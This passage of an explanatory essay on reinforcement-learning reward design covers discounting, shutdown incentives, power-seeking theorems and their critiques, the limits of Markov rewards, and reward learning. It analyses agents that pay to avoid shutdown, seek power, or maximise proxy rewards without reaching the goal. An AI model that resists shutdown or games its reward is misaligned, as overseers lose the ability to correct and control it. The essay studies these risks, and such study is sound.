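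More encouragingly, Pitis also proves that for any γ below 1, exactly one reward function gives the correct value to the best policy and to every one-step departure from it. The designer of the boat did something similar by raising the prize. But calculating this reward function requires knowing the value of the best behaviour, and designers often use reinforcement learning because they don't know what the best behaviour is. The result also guarantees only that the best policy remains optimal. The model may still assign a higher value to a worse imperfect policy than to a better one, and Pitis thinks every real agent may fall short of the optimum when preferences are as complex as ours.

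### Training with a discount that nobody wants

Designers often want the largest total reward over a task with a definite end, and discount only because training works better that way. *Reward Tweaking* (2020) gives a small example of what can go wrong. Going left gives a reward of 0.5 now and 0.5 a step later, for a total of 1. Going right gives nothing now and 2 a step later. The discounted values are 0.5(1 + γ) and 2γ, so the agent goes right only if γ is above 1/3. Below this *critical discount*, an agent that perfectly optimises the discounted return gets the smaller total.

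Li and colleagues looked for the same problem in more realistic tasks. In one, a simulated robot has to visit 15 zones as fast as possible. In another, each zone also has a deadline. In a third, the robot has to make six zones the same colour. The robot earns rewards along the way, so scarce feedback can't explain poor results. At γ = 0.99, a common setting for simulated robots, a reward a thousand steps away is discounted to about 0.00004 of its value.

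They trained PPO, a standard algorithm, with γ at 0.99, 0.9975 and 1, and scored every agent on the undiscounted total. The agents with lower values of γ did better on all three tasks, even though only those with γ = 1 were trained on the measure used for scoring. Discounting changed the objective slightly, but PPO was too unstable without it to optimise the undiscounted total well.

The researchers then modified PPO to predict both the mean and variance of returns, and to make smaller updates where the variance is high. With this change, undiscounted training roughly matched or beat ordinary discounted PPO on every task, and did significantly better on the task with deadlines. On that task, another method designed for the undiscounted objective beat discounted PPO when the researchers scored both without a discount, but lost when they scored both at γ = 0.99. A difference in skill alone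 wouldn't explain this reversal, so the two objectives must favour different behaviour.

It can also be unclear which objective an algorithm is optimising. Many algorithms train a policy, called the actor, alongside a value estimate, called the critic. In theory, when the aim is discounted return, the critic should discount future rewards and the policy update at step t should carry a factor of γᵗ. *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Zhang, Laroche and colleagues, 2020) reports that practitioners usually discount in the critic but omit γᵗ from the policy update. The setting γ = 0.99 in a configuration file is therefore only a rough guide to what training will favour.

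### Keeping to a plan

Fixed discounting makes an agent easier to oversee in one respect, because the agent will keep preferring its original plan unless it learns something new.

People often don't discount future rewards at a constant rate. Fedus and colleagues imagine a stranger who offers $1 million today or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the million now, but if the offer were $1 million in 365 days or $1.1 million in 366, many would wait the extra day. Someone with both preferences will plan to wait and then change their mind when day 365 comes. An agent with a fixed discount factor γ can't reverse its choice like this, because in both cases the extra day multiplies the value of the larger sum by one more factor of γ. If its daily γ is above about 0.91, it waits both times, and otherwise it takes the million both times.

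*Hyperbolic* discounting gives a reward t days away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), which matches much of the evidence on how people, monkeys, rats and pigeons discount rewards. With k = 1, $1.1 million tomorrow is worth $550,000, so the agent takes $1 million today instead. If both payments are delayed by a year, they are worth about $3,000 and $2,730, so the agent plans to wait the extra day for the larger one. People who approved that plan couldn't rely on the agent to carry it out, even if its rewards and knowledge stayed the same. Fedus and colleagues nevertheless built agents that approximate hyperbolic discounting by learning values for many different γ at once and combining them.

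They drew on a result by Peter Sozou, who showed in 1998 that hyperbolic discounting can be reasonable for an agent that doesn't know how dangerous the world is. If the agent is unsure about the risk per step, and its uncertainty has a particular exponential form, its chance of surviving to time t is exactly 1/(1 + kt). But surviving a year is evidence that the risk is low. An agent that used this evidence would discount less steeply on day 365 and stick to its plan to wait. An agent that changes its mind does so because it applies the original curve afresh each day.

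Exponential discounting is the only time-consistent kind if the discount depends only on delay. Hutter studies discounts that depend on the time step instead. If the reward at step k has a weight of 1/(k(k + 1)), half of the remaining weight falls in the next 10 steps for an agent at step 10, and in the next 1,000 steps for an agent at step 1,000. The agent looks further ahead as it ages, but its plans stay consistent. Hutter finds this somewhat appealing because people seldom plan ahead for more than about as many years as they have lived.

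An agent with consistent plans can still make different choices at different ages. With this kind of discount, the boat would race if it faced its choice at step 50 but circle if it faced the same choice at step 100, because the lagoon's later rewards would count for more. Tests on a young agent might therefore be misleading about how an old one would behave.

Looking a fixed number of steps ahead, as chess programs often do, can cause a worse problem. In Hutter's example, an agent can claim a prize only once, and the prize is worth (k − 1)/k at step k, so its value rises slightly with each step. An agent that looks two steps ahead always plans to wait now and claim the prize at the next step. It reasons the same way at the next step, so it never claims the prize.

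### Average reward

Designers could avoid choosing γ, and so avoid guessing the right horizon, by having the agent maximise its average reward per step over an endless run. This weights early and late rewards equally.

The problem of the agent that never claims its prize recurs here. An agent with a lifetime of m steps should claim at step m. As m grows without limit, so does the best time to claim. Hutter comments that immortal agents are lazy, because an agent that follows this rule waits forever and gets nothing.

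An average over an endless run is also unaffected by anything that happens only once. The boat would average 1 point per step by circling and 0 by finishing, even if the prize for finishing were a million points. Likewise, if an accident loses the agent a million points but its reward then returns to normal, the long-run average stays the same, so the agent has no reason to avoid the accident. Few people would want an agent to be indifferent to a disaster, but this agent would be, even if its reward function penalised the disaster heavily.

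Hutter proves that the long-run average reward and the discounted value of the far future are equal whenever both converge, with discounted value scaled so that a constant reward of 1 is worth 1. The result holds for any sequence of bounded rewards and a very wide class of discounts, but one measure can converge without the other. If rewards alternate between 1 and 0, the average converges to 0.5, while the discounted value at γ = 0.9 keeps alternating between about 0.53 and 0.47. Much of the theory comparing the two measures also assumes that the agent can eventually recover from any mistake. Hutter points out that this isn't true in the real world, where losing an arm, for example, is irreversible.

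### Paying to stay switched on

An agent earns 1 point per step and finds out that its operators are about to switch it off. If they do, it will earn nothing more. It can prevent the shutdown by giving up 20 points now.

By preventing shutdown, the agent would protect future reward worth γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ). This is 9 points at γ = 0.9, so the agent lets the operators switch it off, but 99 points at γ = 0.99, so it prevents the shutdown. The break-even point is γ = 20/21, or about 0.952.

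Staying on is how the agent earns points, so it has a reason to stay on even without a survival term in its reward function or any fear of being off. The same calculation would apply if it earned the points for something people are glad of, such as cleaning a hospital. One remedy is to make the agent more short-sighted by lowering γ, which designers sometimes do on purpose. Another is to change the reward for being off. If being off at the operators' request also earned 1 point per step, the agent would have no reason to give up any points to stay on. A desirable goal therefore has to account for people's wish to be able to stop the agent, as well as score the agent's work correctly.

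### Do most goals favour staying on?

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked how common this incentive is across all possible reward functions. They define the power of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over a range of reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the best return available from state s. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one reward. If the agent can instead stay where it is or move to a second state and stay there, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two rewards.

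Turner and colleagues define "most" reward functions by taking any set of rewards and counting all the ways of shuffling them among the states. Suppose an agent can switch off for good or settle permanently in one of two rooms, and the rewards for these three outcomes are 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Switching off has the highest reward in two of the six orders, so staying on is optimal in the other four. With 99 rooms, staying on is optimal in 99 percent of orders.

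Some of Turner and colleagues' theorems hold for any γ, but only if one option contains an exact relabelled copy of everything another option offers, which they describe as a hard condition to satisfy. Their results on average reward apply much more widely. For most shuffles of the rewards, an agent that maximises average reward will avoid a given terminal state if it could end up in enough other places. In Pac-Man, dying leads to a single "game over" screen, whereas staying alive leaves thousands of possible endings. This result depends on foresight, because an agent with γ = 0 compares only the next states and ignores any options beyond them.

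All these theorems concern exactly optimal policies in fully observable environments with a finite number of states. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to hold more generally. They also conjecture, but don't prove, that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to decision-makers that need not be optimal, provided that changing some parameter can redirect them towards different outcomes.

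But training doesn't pick a goal at random from every possible reward function. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to allow for this. They assume that a trained agent learns a reward function that may differ from the real one but must make the agent's behaviour optimal in every situation it met in training. For example, in one version of the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fitted everything the agent had done. Krakovna and Kramar then consider an agent in a new situation, where it can either shut down or carry on.

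If a compatible goal makes shutting down optimal, we can swap its reward for the shutdown state with its reward for an unfamiliar state that the agent could visit repeatedly. The new goal fits the training record just as well, because neither state came up in training, but it makes carrying on optimal, because the agent can collect the higher reward repeatedly instead of once. If n states are suitable for this swap, every goal that makes shutdown optimal has n counterparts that make carrying on optimal. So avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals, which is 90 percent if there are nine suitable states.

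The number of suitable states depends on γ, because the agent's discounted number of visits to the state must be greater than 1. If the agent can reach a state on the third step and return every five steps, γ must be above about 0.81. If it takes 50 steps to get there and 50 to return, γ must be above about 0.986. For a more far-sighted agent, the theorem therefore shows that a larger share of goals favour avoiding shutdown.

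Krakovna and Kramar explicitly assume that the agent learns a goal drawn at random from the compatible ones. They also assume that there are finitely many states and actions, that γ is high, and that the agent can't get back from the new situation to any state it knew in training. In their model, rewards are never negative and shutdown is rewarded only once, whereas in the model of Turner and colleagues a terminal state keeps giving reward forever. The last two assumptions put shutdown at a disadvantage from the start. An agent that lost a point at every step would do better to stop as soon as possible. Turner mentions a video game agent that learned to die on purpose before reaching a level where points were harder to get.

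### What the counting arguments leave out

Thorstad objects that an agent acts on the rewards it has, not on shuffled versions of them. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less. Most shuffles of these numbers would make it avoid shutdown, but that doesn't show that the agent nearly had such values. Thorstad compares this to seeing an old lady cross the street, when he would like to help her and thinks it would be terrible to rob, blackmail or murder her. Most shuffles of these values would make him a criminal, and adding more possible crimes would raise the proportion, but it would hardly make him more likely to have become one.

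He also shows that the count depends heavily on how we describe the environment. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. With two rooms and 98 permanent dreams, the simple count above would make Dreamland optimal in 98 percent of orders. If that is a good prediction, designers can easily make agents safe. If it isn't, because a sensible agent would see all the dreams as much the same, we should also doubt predictions that rest on shutdown being only one state among many.

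This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the theorems to predict what a particular system will do. It affects Krakovna and Kramar's argument less, since they count only the goals that training leaves open. But they still treat all of these goals as equally likely, and a very broadly trained model may carry familiar values into unfamiliar situations much less randomly.

An agent could also avoid shutdown without trying to take over. Turner and colleagues use "power" to mean being well placed to achieve one's goals, and as Thorstad says, an agent could want this in order to save the whales. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) likewise concludes that the usual argument for self-preservation needs substantial extra assumptions before it supports fears of a catastrophe. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more favourable to the idea that power helps with most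 goals, but criticises the theorems for assuming particular decision situations and an agent that maximises a discounted sum of rewards. The criticism about discounted rewards matters less here, because reinforcement learning usually aims to maximise such a sum.

A trained policy may not share that aim. *The Veto Variable* (2026) says it is an open question whether today's most advanced systems represent shutdown as a loss at all, and notes that Turner himself has argued that trained policies don't optimise reward. The example of the agent that gives up 20 points to stay on doesn't depend on any of these counts, since we know its rewards and its γ. The dispute is about how often training will produce such an agent.

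### One reward for a whole episode

When developers give a language model a single reward at the end of its answer, γ matters much less. In the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, every token in an answer shares the same score, which amounts to setting γ to 1 within the answer. If γ were 0.99 per token, a reward of 1 for a correct answer would be worth about 0.37 at the start of a 100-token answer and about 0.00004 at the start of a 1,000-token answer. The discount would strongly favour short answers, even though the model is supposed to reason at length.

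With γ = 1, the formula 1/(1 − γ) gives an infinite horizon, but the real horizon is the end of the episode. That might be a few hundred tokens for a chatbot. For an agent that works on software all day and gets its reward in the evening, it is a day. Developers who move from short answers to long tasks are therefore training their models over a longer horizon, even if they never change γ.

Events that happen after the reward is assigned can affect training only if the reward is based on a prediction of them. A reward model might give a low score to financial advice that would ruin someone in five years, but that score would depend on predicted ruin, because the training episode ends long before the ruin would happen.

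The incentive to avoid shutdown also changes. Suppose an agent has an 80 percent chance of earning a reward of 1 when it completes its task. Stopping it early reduces its expected reward by 0.8, however many steps remain. Once it has received the reward, it gains nothing by continuing to run, so its training objective gives it a reason to avoid interruption only until it completes the task. The trained policy could still have a goal that extends beyond the episode, because such a goal might lead to the same behaviour during training.

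## Turning intentions into a reward function

A designer who knows what they want still has to express it as a reward function. They can write the function by hand or have a program learn it from people's behaviour and choices. Standard reinforcement learning needs a single number for each step, and some goals can't be expressed that way, however careful the designer is.

### Which goals fit a reward function

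*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) sets out the conditions under which the reward hypothesis holds, meaning that pursuing a goal amounts to maximising an expected sum of rewards. The paper treats a goal as a ranking of histories, where a history is the full sequence of what the agent observes and does. Because outcomes are uncertain, the goal must also rank lotteries, such as an even chance of one history or another.

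They prove that a reward function can represent a goal if and only if the goal satisfies five axioms. Four come from expected utility theory. *Completeness* means that for every pair of lotteries, either one is preferred or the two are equally good. *Transitivity* rules out circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. *Independence* means that mixing the same third outcome into both options never reverses a preference. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to a coin toss between a banana and chocolate. *Continuity* means that if a banana ranks between an apple and chocolate, some lottery between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.

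These four axioms would be enough if the reward could depend on the whole history. The designer could simply reward each step by the amount it adds to the utility of the history so far. But computing this reward could require a complete memory of everything that has happened. Standard reward functions are *Markov*, which means that they depend only on the latest step. The fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, makes a Markov reward possible. It requires the utility u of a history to have the form

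u(t · h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

where t · h is the history h with one extra step t in front. The extra step adds its own reward and shrinks the importance of everything after it by a discount, which can vary from step to step as it does in Pitis's theory. An agent with such a goal never ranks two possible futures differently because of what it did earlier.

Psychologists have found that people violate the axioms of expected utility theory in many ways. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of the person pursuing it, so someone who behaves inconsistently can still have a coherent goal. That seems right, but some goals that designers deliberately choose also violate the axioms.

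Suppose a designer wants the fastest boat with a crash risk of at most 10 percent. Plan A has a speed of 5 and a risk of 10 percent. Plan B has a speed of 8 and a risk of 20 percent, so the designer must choose A. Now suppose there is an even chance that the race is cancelled, which would make speed and risk both zero. Plan A then averages a speed of 2.5 with a 5 percent risk, and plan B averages 4 with a 10 percent risk. Both are within the limit and B is faster, so the designer now prefers B, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give a more abstract example of the same problem. We could call this a fault in the goal, since the chance of a cancelled race seems a poor reason to switch plans, but a designer who does want a limit on average risk can't express it exactly as a single reward.

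### Keeping to one side

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) defined a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of courses of events. They found tasks of each type that no Markov reward can capture. In one, an agent on a grid may move in any direction, provided it always moves in the same direction.

A smaller case shows why this fails. A boat shuttles between two buoys and can pass each on the left or the right. Either side is fine as long as the boat keeps to the same side, because other boats need to know where it will be. Let L₁ and R₁ be the rewards for passing the first buoy on the left and right, and L₂ and R₂ the corresponding rewards at the second.

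Always passing on the left must earn more than passing the first buoy on the left and the second on the right, so L₂ must be greater than R₂. Always passing on the right must earn more than passing the first on the right and the second on the left, so R₂ must also be greater than L₂, which is impossible. If the designer asks only that both acceptable policies be optimal, left and right must earn the same reward at each buoy, which makes the unacceptable policies optimal too.

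The designer can avoid this problem by adding the side of the boat's last pass to the state and giving a point whenever the boat passes on that side again. Or they can reward only passes on the left. This rules out always passing on the right, which the designer would also have accepted, but a boat that maximises the reward will behave acceptably.

Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that for any deterministic policy, there is a reward function that makes it optimal. They think making the intended policy optimal is too weak a test, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the optimal policy. The reward therefore also has to rank imperfect policies correctly.

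Abel and colleagues provide an efficient algorithm that, for a small environment the designer knows completely, either produces a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. They tried it on randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions, and under nearly all conditions some of the sets had no suitable reward function. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know which of these environments the agent will operate in may therefore be unable to write a suitable reward function.

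### Several aims, risk and keeping options open

Skalse and Abate examine three kinds of task that people often care about. The first involves several objectives, such as making a taxi safe, punctual and energy-efficient. They prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking based on several rewards only if that ranking is equivalent to ranking by a weighted sum of those rewards, with fixed weights.

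A designer might judge a ferry that serves two islands by whichever island gets the worse service on average. One policy carries 10 people from the north island and none from the south, and another does the opposite. A third tosses a coin at the start to decide between them, so on average it carries 5 from each. The designer scores the first two at 0 and the third at 5. But under any reward function, the expected return of the coin-tossing policy is halfway between those of the other two, so it can't exceed both.

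A reward function also cannot express strict priorities, except in trivial cases. A designer who wants safety first and speed only as a tie-breaker could give safety a very large weight. This can produce the right optimal policy in a small environment, but with any finite weight, a large enough gain in speed outweighs a small enough loss of safety.

Attitudes to risk are another problem. Many people would prefer a policy that always earns 5 to one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists can model this preference by applying a function that flattens out, such as the square root, to each total. The safe policy then scores about 2.24, while the gamble averages about 1.66. Skalse and Abate prove that, when γ is at least 0.5, no Markov reward can reproduce such transformed totals for every possible course of events. Rewards add up one step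 at a time, whereas a cautious agent's decision about a gamble may depend on how much it has already collected.

Finally, people often care about what an agent *could* do. "Always be able to return to the start" requires a boat to avoid places it can't get back from, such as the water below a weir, whether or not it ever returns. Skalse and Abate call such tasks *modal*. An ordinary reward can express a modal task in any one environment, for instance by penalising every place with no way back, but someone has to list those places, and the list will be wrong on another river. The wish to be able to switch an agent off, which caused trouble in the discussion of γ, is also about what remains possible.

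Skalse and Abate cite specialised algorithms for all three kinds of task. These limits therefore apply only to reinforcement learning with a single Markov reward.

### Why hand-written rewards miss

Even when a suitable reward function exists, the designer has to find it. Everitt and Hutter give several reasons why a reward function written in advance is unlikely to match what the designer wants.

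People don't fully know what they want, and moral philosophers haven't agreed on what people should want. Everitt and Hutter borrow an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, of a future in which a single happy experience repeats everywhere until the end of the universe. This future would score extremely well on happiness, but most people find it repulsive because it lacks variety and growth. A designer might not think to include variety and growth in a list of values until they saw a future without them.

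Designers also can't put everything they do know into a program, because programs have bugs and time and computing power are limited. Abel and colleagues quote a remark that it is hard to set a meaningful penalty for scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork, and a household robot would need many such penalties.

The reward program also usually lacks direct access to the state of the world, so it has to work from the agent's actions and observations. A vacuum cleaner that earns reward for seeing no dirt could point its sensors at a clean patch of floor. Some agents might also be able to interfere with the reward process itself, a problem large enough to need separate treatment.

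An agent that starts out acting at random may never reach a distant goal if that is all it is rewarded for, so designers sometimes also reward progress, which can introduce a further error. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* cites a 1998 experiment in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded an agent for steering a bicycle closer to its goal. The agent circled the goal at varying distances, collecting reward indefinitely without arriving.

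Andrew Ng and colleagues published a remedy in 1999. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called a *potential*, for how promising it is. Moving from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose γ is 1 and the potential is minus the distance to the goal in metres. The bicycle gains a point for each metre it moves closer and loses a point for each metre it moves away, so riding in a circle earns nothing overall. More generally, the potential of each state after the first is added once and subtracted once, and the discounting makes the two terms cancel. Over an endless discounted run with bounded potentials, only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. The agent can't change where it started, so this *potential shaping* can speed up learning without changing which policy is best.

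### Learning the reward from people

Designers can try to infer the reward function instead of writing it. Every inference method needs data about people and an assumption about how the data relate to what those people want.

In learning from comparisons, the data are choices between pairs of short clips of behaviour. The usual assumption is that people tend to choose the clip with the higher total reward, and that they make fewer mistakes when the difference is large. In symbols, the probability that someone chooses clip h over clip h′ is

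P(h over h′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(G − G′))

where G and G′ are the total rewards in the two clips. If the totals are equal, the person is equally likely to choose either. A difference of 1 gives a 73 percent chance of choosing the better clip, and a difference of 2 gives 88 percent. The learning algorithm looks for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. It uses people's inconsistency as evidence, because a clip that wins 88 percent of the time must be better by more than one that wins 73 percent of the time.

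Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain a set of demonstrations, such as recordings of an expert racing a boat. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, 2025) explains that this requires a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how a person's actions depend on their preferences. Most behavioural models treat people as optimal apart from some random noise. Researchers also use the method to study animals and to imitate skilled behaviour. For imitation, the inferred reward can be useful even if it is wrong about the demonstrator's motives, but a system meant to serve someone's wishes needs to get those motives right.

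Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed two related approaches. In one, the *assistance game*, a person and an agent act in the same environment and both aim to maximise the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The agent learns about the reward from whatever the person does, including giving instructions and corrections. The basic version assumes that the person knows what they want and acts sensibly to get it, which may include going out of their way to show the agent something. Because the agent is unsure of its goal, it has a reason to pay attention to the person, but learning while acting can also let it influence what it learns.

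*Inverse reward design* treats the reward function a designer has written as evidence of what they want. It assumes that this reward leads to good behaviour in the environments the designer had in mind, but not necessarily in others. Suppose a designer gives a point per target after looking only at courses where every target lies on the racing line. That reward makes sense whether they care about targets or about racing. On a course with targets in a lagoon off the racing line, the agent should therefore be unsure whether those targets are worth anything, and a cautious agent would keep to the racing line.

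### Why the data don't settle the reward

Even with unlimited demonstrations or comparisons, several reward functions can fit the data equally well, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. One cause is potential shaping, which adds a term to the reward that lowers the long-run value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s). The gaps between actions don't change, so the best action stays the best. An observer who sees only which actions an expert prefers therefore can't tell whether the expert's reward includes the term.

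This ambiguity does little harm if we want a good policy, because the same policy is optimal under all the candidate rewards. Other ambiguities matter more. For example, if an expert has raced only where every target lies on the racing line, we can't tell whether the expert wants to hit targets or go fast.

The problem gets worse when people make systematic mistakes. The man who bets every night may enjoy betting and be good at getting what he enjoys, he may want money and misjudge the odds, or he may hate betting and be unable to stop. His behaviour is the same in all three cases, so we can't infer what he wants from his behaviour alone.

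Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that we can't work out what someone wants by choosing the simplest explanation of their behaviour. Once we have described what a person does, we need to add very little to say that they are perfectly rational and want exactly that. We need to add about as little to say that they are perfectly irrational and want the opposite, or that they want nothing and act from habit. The explanation we would normally believe has to describe both the person's values and their particular weaknesses, so it is probably more complicated than any of these. To choose it, we need assumptions about human values or human error that don't come from the behaviour itself.

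Those assumptions will be wrong to some degree. Skalse remarks that a complete account of how human behaviour relates to preferences would answer many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science, whereas the standard behavioural models are very simple. Researchers can add detail to the models or learn a model from data, but any realistic model will contain some error. The important question is therefore whether a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct reward.

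In many cases, nobody can guarantee that a reward function inferred from behaviour is accurate. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Skalse and Alessandro Abate, identifies which kinds of error can be tolerated under each of the standard models of how behaviour depends on reward. Their follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), shows that for a very wide class of models, arbitrarily small errors in the observed policy, the assumed discount factor or the assumed workings of the environment are enough to remove any guarantee of an accurate reward.

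Under the logistic formula, a small error in choice probabilities can produce a much larger error in the inferred reward. If someone picks the worse of two options once in a thousand times, the formula implies a difference in reward of about 6.9. If they pick it once in a million times, the implied difference is about 13.8, twice as large. The two probabilities differ by less than 0.001, so a few accidental choices could account for the change.

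Suppose the boat can either circle for 1 point per step or finish ten steps away, and someone chooses to finish. If we assume that their discount factor γ is 0.99, we must conclude that finishing is worth more than about 110.6 points to them. If their γ is really 0.9, any value above about 28.7 points would explain the choice. An agent with our inflated estimate might give up far too much of something else to finish.

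These results concern worst-case guarantees. An inferred reward may still be good enough for a narrow task, particularly if people can check the behaviour it produces. The results undermine the more ambitious hope that watching people closely enough will reveal what they want.

### Mistaking means for ends

The standard model of comparisons assumes that people judge a clip only by the reward inside it, but in practice they also think about what will happen next. This error can have severe effects. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, an assistant sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. The assistant can't tell from this choice alone whether she likes the taste of vegetables, in which case it should cook them more often, or dislikes them but wants to be healthy, in which case it should look for healthier ice cream.

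The paper's main example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a *common* state with a reward of 0. From there it can try to move to an *instrumental* state, succeeding with a small probability ε at each step. The instrumental state has a reward of −1, and the agent can stay there or move on to the *terminal goal*, which has a large reward M. After that it returns to the common state. The person wants the highest average reward per step.

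With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, a full cycle takes about 102 steps, 100 of them in the common state. The agent earns 99 points per cycle, or about 0.97 per step. The worst it can do is stay in the instrumental state forever, which earns −1 per step.

Suppose the proxy reward gives the instrumental state +5 instead of −1, because being there is a good sign. The full cycle then earns 105 proxy points, or about 1.03 per step, while staying put earns 5 per step. An agent that maximises the proxy therefore stays in the instrumental state, which is the worst policy by the person's standard. With these numbers, any proxy reward above about 0.99 for the instrumental state has the same effect, even though the terminal goal is still worth 100.

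To say how far a proxy confuses means with ends, the paper treats it as a mixture

(1 − β) r + β V

where r is the true reward, V is the value of each state under the best policy, and β is the degree of confusion. In the example, V for the instrumental state is only about 2 points below V for the goal, because the goal is one step away. Their true rewards differ by 101. A mixture with β just over 2 percent is enough to make staying put optimal.

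The paper's first theorem shows more generally that, for any fixed degree of confusion above zero, the worst policy maximises the proxy once M is large enough and ε is small enough. The theorem covers only this three-state environment, so it doesn't show that slight confusion is always disastrous. The paper predicts similar trouble where people can't often reach the really good states, and where the agent can linger in unrewarding states that lead to them.

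Ordinary learning from comparisons can produce far more than 2 percent confusion. Suppose people judge a clip by its reward plus the value of the state where it ends, but the learning algorithm assumes they judge only the reward. Suppose also that the clips show single steps from the same starting point, and that there are enough of them to link all the states. With unlimited data, the learned reward then equals the value function plus a constant, so it measures only how promising each state is. In the three-state example with ε = 0.01, this proxy favours the worst policy whenever M is above about 1.01. With longer clips, the algorithm learns a mixture of reward and value.

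The Montezuma's Revenge agent that stayed at the top of its ladder is a real case of a learned reward favouring a step on the way to success. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* also describes a hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion briefly, then for longer and longer. A reward learned from therapists' choices might give credit for each brief success. Since the system gets no more reward from a patient who is cured and leaves, the strategy that earns the most reward could be to repeat the first exercise forever.

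Shutdown can go wrong in the same way. People who want an agent to switch off will tend to approve of steps towards switching off. An agent rewarded for these steps may earn the most reward by repeating them without ever switching off. In the discussion of γ, by contrast, the agent avoided shutdown to keep earning reward from its work.

### The model of choice matters

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose a better assumption about how people compare clips. In their example, a robot should reach some treasure quickly and loses a point for every step. Clip A shows it taking one step to the left, and clip B shows it taking two steps towards the treasure. The total reward is −1 for A and −2 for B, so the standard model predicts that people will prefer A. Most would presumably choose B, because it leaves the robot closer to the treasure.

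Someone might still choose A if they wrongly believed that leaving the grid on the left would bring the robot back on the right, near the treasure. An earlier alternative to the standard model scores each action by how close it comes to the best available one. It accounts for people's foresight but assumes their beliefs are correct. An agent that used this model and knew that the grid doesn't wrap around would infer that the person wanted something at the left-hand edge.

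Marklund and Van Roy instead assume that people judge a clip by its reward plus their own, possibly mistaken, estimate of what will follow. The algorithm learns the reward and the estimate as separate functions. It can then attribute the choice of A to a false belief about the grid, and an agent with a correct map can use the reward without the belief. In chess, the algorithm could learn that people like capturing the queen because they expect it to help them win, so the agent should ignore the queen if there is a better way to win.

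Under two axioms, if a reward and an estimate of future reward together account for a person's preferences between clips, the reward is provably aligned. Learning both also works if people in fact judge only the reward inside the clip. But an algorithm that assumes people judge only that reward can learn the wrong one from people who also consider what comes after the clip. The algorithm's assumption about people can therefore determine whether the learned reward is aligned, even when the same people make the same choices.

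The axioms require that a reward function can represent the person's goal, and that the person imagines the future consistently, as if one fixed policy and one set of rules generated it. Real people are probably less orderly. The later paper on means and ends acknowledges that separating the two perfectly may be too difficult, and its three-state example shows how much damage even a slightly incomplete separation could do.

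### Rewards for language models

When developers score a language model's whole answer at once, the score can depend on everything in it, so some of the limits on Markov rewards no longer apply. For example, the score could reward consistent spelling, whether British or American, which is the same kind of rule as keeping to one side of the buoys.

A reward model trained on comparisons typically applies the logistic formula to one score per answer instead of a sum over steps. The people who compare answers can still confuse means and ends. Someone choosing between two answers to a legal question may prefer the one with more citations, because citations are usually a sign of care. The reward model may then learn to give higher scores to answers with more citations, whether or not the citations support the answer.

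Developers can also write down what they want as principles, such as "don't sound more certain than the evidence allows", and have a second language model score answers against them. Jagadeesh and colleagues showed in 2026 that rewarding broad qualities such as honesty can improve behaviour well beyond the training conversations. With written principles, developers don't need a formula for honesty, but the reward then depends on how the judging model interprets the word, so a model that mistakes a confident tone for honesty will reward confidence.

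A *rubric* divides the judgement into separate criteria, often written for one question, and gives points for each. For a question about medicine, a rubric might give 4 points for the correct dose, 3 for a clear explanation and 3 for a considerate tone. A clear and considerate answer with the wrong dose would then score 6, while a curt, confusing answer with the right dose would score only 4. This is the weakness of fixed weights again, but here the developers can easily avoid it by giving 0 to any answer with the wrong dose.

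That remedy works within a single answer, but training still maximises the average score over many answers, so the problem with risk remains. A policy that gives a perfect answer nine times in ten and a wrong dose the other time averages 9 points, so it ranks above a policy that always gives the right dose and scores 8, though most patients would prefer the latter.

Automatic checks, like those used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, don't require a model of human choice. But someone still has to write them, and Everitt and Hutter's reasons apply to them as much as to any other hand-written reward. A programmer may want code that is correct, secure and easy to maintain, while the unit tests cover only a few inputs and outputs. People value a passed test mainly as evidence that the software works, so rewarding passed tests also treats a means as an end.

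## What strong optimisation does to an imperfect reward

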